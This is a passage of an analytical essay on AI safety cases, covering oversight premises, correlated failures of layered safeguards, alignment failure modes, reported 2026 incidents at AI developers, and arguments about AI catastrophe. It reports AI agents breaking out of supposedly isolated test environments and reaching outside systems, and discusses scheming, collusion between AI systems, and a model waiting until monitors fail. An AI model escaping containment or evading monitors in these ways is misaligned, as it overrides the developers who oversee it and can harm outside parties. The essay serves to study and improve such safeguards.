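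Finally, a reader who finds a dangerous suggestion must be able to stop the experiment. If only the director can do that and she is on a plane, the experiment will continue despite the discovery. The reviewer should ask for the name of someone who can stop the work at any hour and the date they last tested their ability to do so.

Oversight fails if any one of these four premises fails. If each premise holds for 95% of the dangerous reports and the premises fail independently, the readers will stop 0.95⁴ of those reports, or about 81%, which is well short of "every report".

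The institute can test all four at once by adding faulty reports to those being reviewed and counting how many the readers stop. A good result would be only limited evidence that the readers are reliable, because readers who miss one faulty report in ten would still catch all 20 in a test of 20 about 12% of the time. Planted faults are also probably easier to spot than real ones, as are routes removed from a list to test reviewers.

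Somebody outside the team should look for further faults in the argument. OpenAI's September guidelines formally require this. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another staff member must look for holes in the safety case, estimate the risk separately and set out both in a written dissent, and that the training team must respond to it. This dissent is a small counter-case, and it will work better if the dissenter doesn't report to the authors' manager.

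### What would void the case?

Some doubts will remain. A reader might miss a small error in a report about low-voltage tests, but the director can accept that doubt and sign for it because the worst result is a ruined sample. She can't do the same with the password server, because nobody has yet found out whether it is inside the boundary. Calling that a residual doubt would hide the fact that the work is unfinished.

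The institute should also write down which events would make the argument stop holding, and what happens then. These might be:

- The supplier replaces the assistant with a new version.
- Somebody connects new equipment to the basement network.
- One of the two chemists leaves.
- The assistant writes more than 12 reports in a day.
- Anybody finds a connection that is not on the list.

An ordinary employee could notice any of these events, and each contradicts a particular premise. The assistant should stop when any of them happens and start again only after somebody has repaired the argument. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines include a similar rule, under which a plan to pause all affected training takes effect at once if a new finding, such as a security weakness, could invalidate the safety case. "If the risk becomes unacceptable" would be a poor condition for stopping, because people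 would argue about it while the assistant kept running.

It is less obvious how to treat an attempt that fails. If the assistant tries to use a closed connection and nothing happens, the boundary has held. But the director may have expected an assistant that would not try, and one that does is likely to try again, perhaps elsewhere. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if something prevents it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. He says this is what he most misses in the guidelines. The institute would do well to add it to the list, since a blocked attempt can reveal a problem before it causes harm.

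### When are two layers better than one?

For most routes the director has only one layer of protection, though she may feel that the isolated network and the readers give her two. The isolated network does not stop a dangerous report, because reports leave the basement with the institute's approval. A forgotten connection bypasses the readers. If each safeguard fails independently 1 time in 100, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 in 50, which is worse than either alone.

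Two layers multiply protection only when they guard the same route, so that both have to fail for the route to open. Suppose the institute adds an alarm that cuts the power to the network when anything crosses the boundary. A route over a connection is now open only if the boundary and the alarm both fail. If each fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

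Now suppose that half of each layer's failures have a shared cause. This could be the technician's list, because the boundary closes only the connections on it and the alarm watches only those. Each layer still fails on 100 occasions out of 10,000, but on 50 of these the shared cause disables both layers. Each layer's other 50 failures are independent of the other layer's, so they coincide on an expected 0.25 occasions (50 × 50 / 9,950). Both layers therefore fail together on about 50.25 occasions in 10,000, or 1 in 199. The shared cause has made a joint failure about 50 times as likely, although each layer is as reliable as before.

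Even a small overlap has a large effect:

| Share of each layer's failures that have the shared cause | How often both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

A third layer that depends on the same list would hardly help. With half the failures shared, all three layers would still fail together about 1 time in 200. The institute would gain more from a layer that doesn't use the list, even a much less reliable one. Adding an alarm that fails 1 time in 20 but monitors for any signal leaving the building, whatever its source, would lower the rate of joint failure to about 1 in 4,000.

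All of this assumes that failures occur at random. A system that can choose when to act might wait until both layers are down, and multiplying their failure probabilities would then underestimate the risk even if the layers were independent.

An overlooked route is itself a shared cause of failure across layers. Engineers usually design every layer from the same picture of the system, so if that picture omits a connection, no layer covers it. Adding layers is therefore a poor substitute for searching for overlooked routes.

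### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about methods for training AI systems to behave as people intend. They compared seven techniques against seven "failure modes", meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs, for example in lost performance.
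- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share people's goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models draw the wrong general lesson from training and behave dangerously in new situations.

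The table counts the failure modes that they assign to each technique in their own summary table.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and it learns from the ratings | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another AI system rates the answers by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
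| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that go with concepts like honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | A person splits a task among weaker AI systems, and a new model learns from the combined result | 2 |

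The first three techniques, which fit most easily into how companies train models today, share five failure modes, so a developer that uses all three may have little more protection than with one. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because only the last failure mode, dangerous generalisation, affects both. It also affects every other technique except Scientist AI. It is an open question whether anybody can combine debate with representation engineering in a leading model.

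Dung and Mai conclude that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes but also the highest cost. Their text doesn't quite support the claim about failure modes. Their summary table marks deception and collusion as not being failure modes of iterated amplification, but they say in the discussion that it may be prone to both. That would raise its count from two to four, more than representation engineering, which has two. They also count extreme capabilities as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the discussion, but mark this as unclear in the table.

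The counts are judgements from reading the literature, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. The counts don't show how often the techniques would fail together, because two techniques can both be vulnerable to deceptive models while one may still catch a particular model that the other misses. Dung and Mai acknowledge that their list of seven failure modes is incomplete, and a missing one might affect all seven techniques. They also left out monitoring and safety tests, which a developer would combine with these techniques. But their main advice doesn't depend on the counts. It follows from the arithmetic that research on a less reliable technique can be worth more than research on a more reliable one, if the less reliable one fails for different reasons.

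The institute could draw a similar grid in about an hour. The rows would be its safeguards, and the columns would be things that could disable them, such as the list of connections, the one technician who maintains everything, the password server and the budget. A column with a mark in every row is a shared cause of failure.

### Premises that proved false in 2026

In 2026, several of the premises about the basement turned out to be false at leading AI developers, though they may look too basic to need checking at a company with a large security team.

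In July, AI agents in a security test at OpenAI left an environment that the company believed was isolated and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the false assumption concerned the services that the environment shared with other systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in September an agent in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was designed to have no internet access but was not set up that way. Tests of Anthropic's models were also wrongly assumed to have no internet access; they were misconfigured, and the models reached real organisations.

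Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, adds that Meta reported similar incidents, and that the incidents at Anthropic and Meta all arose in testing by the same outside firm, Irregular. Two companies that hire the same firm share a possible cause of failure, even if they have nothing else in common.

The September incident also tested the premises about oversight. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. So somebody saw what mattered and had time to examine it, but NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours. It should have stopped automatically but didn't, and OpenAI said this caused confusion about whether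 anybody should stop it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, set out a rule for this. If monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A reviewer who read the rule would have marked "can act" as satisfied. Only a drill would have shown that the automatic stop didn't work and that people would hesitate without it.

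These incidents are a poor guide to how often such premises fail, because they include only failures that someone noticed and a company disclosed. They are still reason enough for a reviewer to ask for evidence of each premise, however obvious it seems.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI worked first on the boundary. By August, it had paused some training for two weeks, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and redesigned its network controls. With the new controls, compromising one service should not be enough to reach the internet, which is a claim that the layers fail independently.

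The company kept a few connections for measurements, records and logins, which it knew about and considered acceptable. It then set teams of AI agents to attack them, and according to Business Standard, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. The premise therefore requires showing that each connection is closed to the system in question, as well as knowing that it exists.

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October without live internet access, and the models now practise on a stored copy of the web. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes the company's new standard, that the boundary must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". This is the right standard for a system that can search for routes through the boundary, though it is much harder to meet than a standard that covers only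 accidents.

OpenAI has also made intensive red-teaming part of the safety cases that decide whether training may proceed. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it says that its agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That is encouraging, but the wording leaves room for routes that are hard to exploit, or easy to exploit but likely to set off an alarm. The result therefore relies on the monitors as well as the boundary. It also comes from the company's own models, which found several previously unknown weaknesses. It would help to know how many they found in the last week of the search, since late finds would suggest that more remain.

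The second set of changes concerned oversight. Before August, monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. It now covers all tests and reinforcement learning runs with tools for the more capable models, and uses roughly 20% as much computing power as those models use to produce their output. By November, it also covered all use of tool-using models inside the company.

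OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on the records of the July incident. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop them. But the people who built the system knew about the July incident, so the replay is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a future incident than of how it would have handled that one.

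To make sure that staff can act, OpenAI built Control Room, a central service that can stop any research job from getting further output from a model. Raj reports that if Control Room itself breaks down, it denies all requests, so the models stop. It also works without the cooperation of the job it is stopping. It takes at most 35 seconds to stop a job after somebody or something has decided to do so. In September, most of the two and a half hours passed before that decision. Control Room fixes the means of stopping a job, but the rule about pausing after 30 minutes has to address the delay in deciding. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent results on how well the service performs or said how often it has used it.

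### Are OpenAI's layers independent?

In November, OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it "should not rely on sandboxing alone" for highly capable models. (A sandbox is a closed environment for running software that might do damage.) It now describes four layers of protection and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before it is released to the public.

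Some layers are weaker at some stages than at others. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on the sandbox and on monitoring. IT之家's Chinese summary, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, explains that once employees use the model, it can have access to the wider internet, internal messages and the company's code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. A reviewer should therefore count the layers that guard a particular route at a particular stage, since only one or two of the four on the diagram may do so.

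OpenAI's principle in *How we think about safety and alignment* is to "stack interventions to create safety through redundancy". Stacking creates redundancy only if the layers fail for different reasons, and one of the company's plans makes this less likely. In August, OpenAI wrote that it expects models soon to do most security work, including defending against other models. It sees this as an advantage because the defences would improve along with the models. That is a good reason, and the red-teaming agents have already found weaknesses that people had missed. But if the model in training, its monitor and the models that test its sandbox were trained similarly, they may share blind spots, and Dung and Mai would add that they may collude. Simple monitors that don't use a language model would reduce the overlap.

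In a September post, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that this documentation would "ideally" amount to a safety case. By November, OpenAI was requiring approved safety cases for its agent research. Two months is a short time to reach that goal, so the approved documents may well fall short of what aviation engineers would call a safety case.

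The guidelines are mostly a list of good practices. thezvi thinks that following all of them would be much better than the industry's present habits but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern". He doesn't explain the phrase at length, but the worry is reasonable. A list of safeguards still depends on the premise that it is complete, and a company can carry out every item without anybody having written that premise down. The dissent is the most promising item because its author is free to ask about something that isn't on the list.

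OpenAI has since proposed that other developers accept similar conditions. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models reach an agreed level of capability. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not define that level of capability or what a developer would have to show to pass.

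## Is it reasonable to demand that every route be ruled out?

At their strictest, shared checks like OpenAI's could require that every route to harm be ruled out, including those nobody has thought of. No argument from evidence can do that, so no bridge or medicine could be approved under the same standard.

Suppose 3,000 people take a new medicine in trials and none of them suffers liver failure. If the medicine caused liver failure in one patient in 1,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance would be about 74%. Regulators approve medicines on evidence like this and ask doctors to report problems afterwards. If they insisted on certainty, nobody would get the medicine, and some patients would die of the disease it treats.

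So the objection shows that it is unreasonable to demand certainty. But the engineer still should have considered a crush at the footbridge's stairs, because she could have found that possibility in an afternoon. A reasonable standard has to specify which possibilities she may ignore.

### Zebras and painted mules

The same problem arises with ordinary knowledge. In *Epistemic Operators* (1970), Fred Dretske imagines a father at the zoo who tells his son that the animals in a pen are zebras. Most people would say the father knows this. But if the zoo had carefully painted mules with stripes, they would look the same to him, and he has done nothing to rule this out.

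Dretske answers that the father has to rule out only the relevant alternatives, meaning those that might have come about in the circumstances if the animals were not zebras. A painted mule normally isn't one of them, but that depends on the circumstances. In 2009, a zoo in Gaza couldn't get zebras, so it painted stripes on two donkeys, and a visitor there needed to look more closely.

David Lewis developed a similar view in *Elusive Knowledge* (1996). For Lewis, you know something if your evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those you are properly ignoring. He gave several rules that limit what you may properly ignore. You can never ignore a possibility that is true. If you can't ignore one possibility, you can't ignore any other that closely resembles it. The more disastrous an error would be, the fewer possibilities you may ignore.

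The first two rules are useful to people who write safety cases. If people have been crushed on the stairs of other bridges, the engineer has to consider the stairs on her own. A developer whose model once got out through a shared service has to examine its other shared services, and more carefully than it would examine a spam filter. The last rule is difficult to apply. Under that rule, it was never proper to ignore a route that is really open, even if it was reasonable to miss it, but nobody can apply the rule until someone has found the route.

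Lewis also thought that merely paying attention to a possibility makes it relevant, so the father loses his knowledge as soon as his son asks about painted mules. This would be a bad rule for reviewing safety cases, since anyone could defeat one by mentioning an asteroid strike. Reviewers need some reason to take a doubt seriously, such as a known mechanism or a past incident.

Nobody can give such a reason for a route that nobody has thought of. A reviewer can only ask how often lists of routes for similar systems have turned out to be incomplete, and whether anything would exploit a gap in this one. A zoo usually gains little by painting mules to look like zebras, but an AI system that can search for ways around its safeguards may gain a good deal by finding one, which makes some otherwise remote possibilities relevant.

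### How engineers decide when to stop

British safety law requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. As Feakins and colleagues explain, the person responsible may stop when the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

Suppose the town values preventing a serious injury at $500,000. On the earlier figures, overlooked routes carry about a one in 1,000 chance of such an injury at each festival. A new bridge that removed this risk would be worth $500 per festival, or $25,000 over 50 festivals. The town may decline to build it if it costs $2 million, which is 80 times as much. An afternoon's search that halved the chance that the list is incomplete would be worth $250. The town should pay for the search even if it costs $300, because a cost slightly above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.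 If something were looking for a gap in the list and had an even chance of finding and using it, the same search would be worth $6,250.

ALARP is therefore a sensible way to decide how long a search should last, provided somebody can supply the numbers. Without them, the decision is a matter of opinion. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* complains that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation, and that regulators sometimes tell operators that only a court can decide.

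ALARP is also hard to apply to extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to carry infinite severity, and they think ALARP eases this problem. But if the severity were infinite, no precaution would be disproportionate, and nobody could build anything that carried the risk. ALARP permits a decision to go ahead only if somebody puts a finite value on the harm.

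Under Assurance 2.0, assessors can instead stop when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. "Credible" limits which doubts they must rule out, as "relevant" limits which alternatives a knower must rule out in Dretske's account. This standard doesn't require prices, but someone still has to decide which doubts are credible.

A third approach is to demand more rigour when more depends on a claim being true (its criticality). Carmakers judge criticality by how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid the harm. Many industries use safety integrity levels, which set how reliable a safeguard has to be. Under the general standard for electronic safety systems, a safeguard that is rarely needed may fail up to one in ten of the times it is needed at level 1, but fewer than one in 10,000 at level 4.

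### Which standards work for AI?

All three standards work best for systems with long operating records. In their paper on RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues distinguish four situations by how well anyone can examine the system:

| Situation | What the evidence is about | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists and engineers can test it directly | The system itself | Whether the answer is right |
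| The system exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | The system in tested conditions, and similar systems | Part of the answer |
| The system doesn't exist yet but is of a known kind | Earlier systems, components and established theory | Whether the argument is reasonable |
| Nothing like the system has ever existed | Analogies, history and theory | The quality of the reasoning |

They place RobotCorp's coding agent in the third row and superintelligence in the fourth. Regulators often make critical decisions in the third row, such as whether to license a new reactor design. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to move up the table where they can by deploying a system gradually and learning from it, though gradual deployment would reveal little about a model that waits for a better opportunity.

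AI systems also change faster than people can write about them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and its report on the model's sabotage risk took about six months. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), most of the later work went into finding out from hundreds of people who would notice if the model did something odd and how quickly they would respond. By the time the report appeared, Anthropic had released newer models.

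Scaling rigour to criticality probably transfers best to AI, because a developer can judge how bad a harm would be without knowing the route to it. The failure rates that go with each level are harder to adopt, since nobody has the records to support them for AI. ALARP's duty to take cheap precautions also transfers, but its calculations mostly don't. The "no credible doubt" standard transfers too, though few AI systems would meet it now, and RobotCorp's coding agent did not.

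### Greenblatt's doubts about strict safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to meet a strict safety standard if very capable systems arrive soon. The standard would require a company to show that its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, over its whole lifetime, is below about 0.25%. He gives companies less than a 20% chance of meeting it if, within four years, AI systems outperform the best human experts at virtually all work that people can do remotely.

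He guesses that going ahead without further delay would be roughly acceptable if the risk were below 0.25%, and he has some sympathy for a threshold of 1%. He compares the 0.25% with the annual death rate among people under 50 in rich countries, which is around 0.2%. The comparison is relevant because a delay could also lead to deaths, if AI would have helped to prevent them.

He sees two main obstacles. The company would have to stop the world's most capable state hackers from stealing its model, and it would have to rule out scheming. Even if all the evidence about scheming turned out to be favourable, which he thinks is perhaps 15% likely, he would still put the chance that the model is scheming at around 3%. Lowering that to 0.25% would take further evidence about 13 times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. An argument from oversight might provide that, but he thinks there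 is a 40% chance that a competitive company couldn't achieve even a tenfold improvement at a cost it could bear.

He also points out that it is easier for a system to be safe than for its developers to show that it is. If 80 of 100 such systems are safe, but the developers of all 100 see much the same evidence, none of them can show that theirs is among the 80.

He also doesn't expect a company to stop if it fails to make a safety case. Meeting the standard might take many years, and the company's rivals would overtake it in that time. He thinks a company more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't pause alone, because it could use its own models to reduce the risks from theirs. OpenAI paused some training in 2026, but only for days or weeks, so those pauses don't contradict his view.

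Some defenders of safety cases agree with much of this. Buhl and colleagues accept that several things still have to happen before safety cases can substantially inform decisions about frontier AI. Joshua Clymer, whose paper on inability arguments helped to start the field, does not expect companies to provide high assurance against extinction from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. But he thinks developers could become more than 90% confident that such a system is safe, and perhaps more than 95% confident with a couple of years of careful research. At 95% confidence, the remaining 5% risk would still be 20 times Greenblatt's limit. Clymer and Greenblatt disagree less about what developers can show than they first appear to.

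Clymer expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Working on them made him notice, for example, that a fault could be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. So a safety case can be worth attempting even if nobody finishes it.

### Does arguing for safety bias the people who do it?

Greenblatt also complains that trying to write a safety case puts researchers in the wrong frame of mind. Nancy Leveson, who invented the hazard analysis method STPA, made the same criticism of safety cases in general in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. Leveson thought they should try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

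The Nimrod's safety case supports her argument. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, lists "prior assumptions of safety" among its many faults, along with obscure language and audits that checked only whether people had followed the process. But one example can't show how common the bias is, and the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case did not have to answer a counter-case.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing bad safety cases. They say a good one gathers evidence about risk throughout development, which is what he wants researchers to do. That is a fair description of good practice, but Greenblatt is predicting what companies will produce under pressure, and the history of "paper safety" gives his claim some support.

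Greenblatt's alternative is the risk report. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* describes it as compiling and reviewing the evidence about the current and near-future level of catastrophic risk at an AI company. Greenblatt expects that emphasising safety cases would produce bad ones and make employees less likely to look for evidence of danger. He would still let a developer include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it.

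A reader of Redwood Research's blog doubts that calling the document a risk report rather than a safety case will make much difference to what researchers write. The new name won't remove a company's interest in releasing its product. But a risk report can conclude that a system is dangerous and still be excellent, whereas a safety case that concludes this has failed.

### Anthropic's risk reports

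Anthropic had already chosen a more modest name than "safety case" for its 2025 report on sabotage. Bowman explains that in other fields the term implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics on failures, which AI safety does not have.

The team had first planned three largely independent arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it had no motive to, and that Anthropic would catch it if it tried. None quite worked. Without monitoring, the model could already do a lot of harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that it had no hidden malign aims, but he couldn't rule out rare lapses. No leading developer had all the monitoring needed to make the third argument compelling.

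The team instead argued from the list of nine routes to harm that METR later reviewed. Bowman says the team kept refining the list until they felt reasonably confident that ruling out those nine would rule out sabotage more broadly. So the argument still relied on the list being complete, even though the document had a new name.

In February 2026, a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made risk reports a regular requirement and set rules for external review. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version no longer makes that commitment unconditionally, so a bad risk report would not automatically lead to a pause. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public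 interest, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

The first report under Anthropic's new policy covers what the company calls "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi finds some risks conspicuously missing and proposes a "Risks Not Considered" section, in which the company would explain why it left them out. In some cases a sentence or two would be enough. The section would show readers which omissions were deliberate, though it couldn't list risks the company hadn't thought of.

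A risk report needs a completeness premise if it concludes that the overall risk is low, but not if it only describes the dangers that somebody found. Anyone deciding whether to release a model wants to know the overall risk, so reports tend to need the premise.

### Arguments that no defence will work

Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe can have the same gap. Some of them go through the defences that people have proposed and explain why each one fails:

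1. Defences 1 to n all fail.
2. Every defence that could prevent the catastrophe is one of defences 1 to n.
3. Therefore, nothing will prevent the catastrophe.

Without the second premise the argument is invalid, because a single overlooked defence could be enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" lists more than 30 reasons why AI is likely to kill everyone. One is that there is no task an AI system could do while still too weak to be dangerous that would stop everybody else from building a dangerous one. Part of his evidence is that people have looked for such a task and nobody has successfully named one. As with a search that finds no routes to harm, this is convincing only to the extent that the searchers were likely to find one if it existed.

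Yudkowsky also has a better argument, which covers tasks that nobody has listed. He says that stopping every other developer takes a great deal of power, so no system that can do it is safe merely because it is weak. Critics can test whether that much power is necessary by looking for a defence, such as an international agreement, that doesn't rely on one powerful act by an AI system. Yudkowsky replies that if all the leading developers held back, this would only gain time unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

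He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from 100 years in the future. So he accepts that his list omits some defences that would work, and his completeness premise is only that nobody will find and use one in time.

In his own example, most neural networks for decades used a complicated function that made it hard to train many layers. A much simpler function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, works far better, but researchers took decades to discover and popularise it. This supports his pessimism, because it shows that a simple solution can stay hidden for a long time. But it also means that experts' failure to think of a solution is weak evidence that none is within reach.

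In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a treaty that would ban the development of superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues set out one interpretation of the book's main argument as four claims, all of which it needs:

- Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
- Systems built this way will not have aims compatible with human survival.
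- Such a system would overpower human oversight and escape containment.
- The first lethal failure would be final, and no usable warning would come before it.

The second claim needs a completeness premise about ways to shape a system's aims, and the third needs one about ways to contain or oversee it. Barrett and colleagues point out that the argument assumes developers will keep using current training methods, so it leaves out other methods that might produce safer systems. They suspect it would be hard to dismiss every significant doubt about the argument, as Assurance 2.0 would require. If the four claims were independent and we were justified in being 90% confident in each, we would be justified in being about 66% confident in the conclusion.

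Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that a 66% chance of extinction is more than enough reason to stop, and that the burden of proof lies with the people building the system. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky complains that people respond to warnings by asking how anyone can be sure, when they should offer a plan or a reason why the problem won't arise. He says nobody trying to build such systems looks for flaws as diligently as engineers double-checking an ordinary bridge.

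This is a good reply if the conclusion is that nobody should build superintelligence yet, since safety cases also put the burden of proof on the developer. But it doesn't support the prediction in the book's title. A town should close a footbridge if nobody can show that it will hold, but the lack of proof doesn't show that the bridge will collapse.

The burden of proof alone isn't enough to justify the treaty. Barrett and colleagues note that the treaty also depends on two claims that the book argues far less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that countries must adopt it now. A treaty would have real drawbacks, such as delaying medical advances by years. But because countries could withdraw from a treaty and extinction would be permanent, the case for a treaty doesn't require near certainty that everyone would otherwise die.

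Yudkowsky himself doesn't ask developers to rule out every route to harm. He writes that he would accept a powerful AI system that completed some crucial task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he doesn't believe developers are on course to achieve even that.
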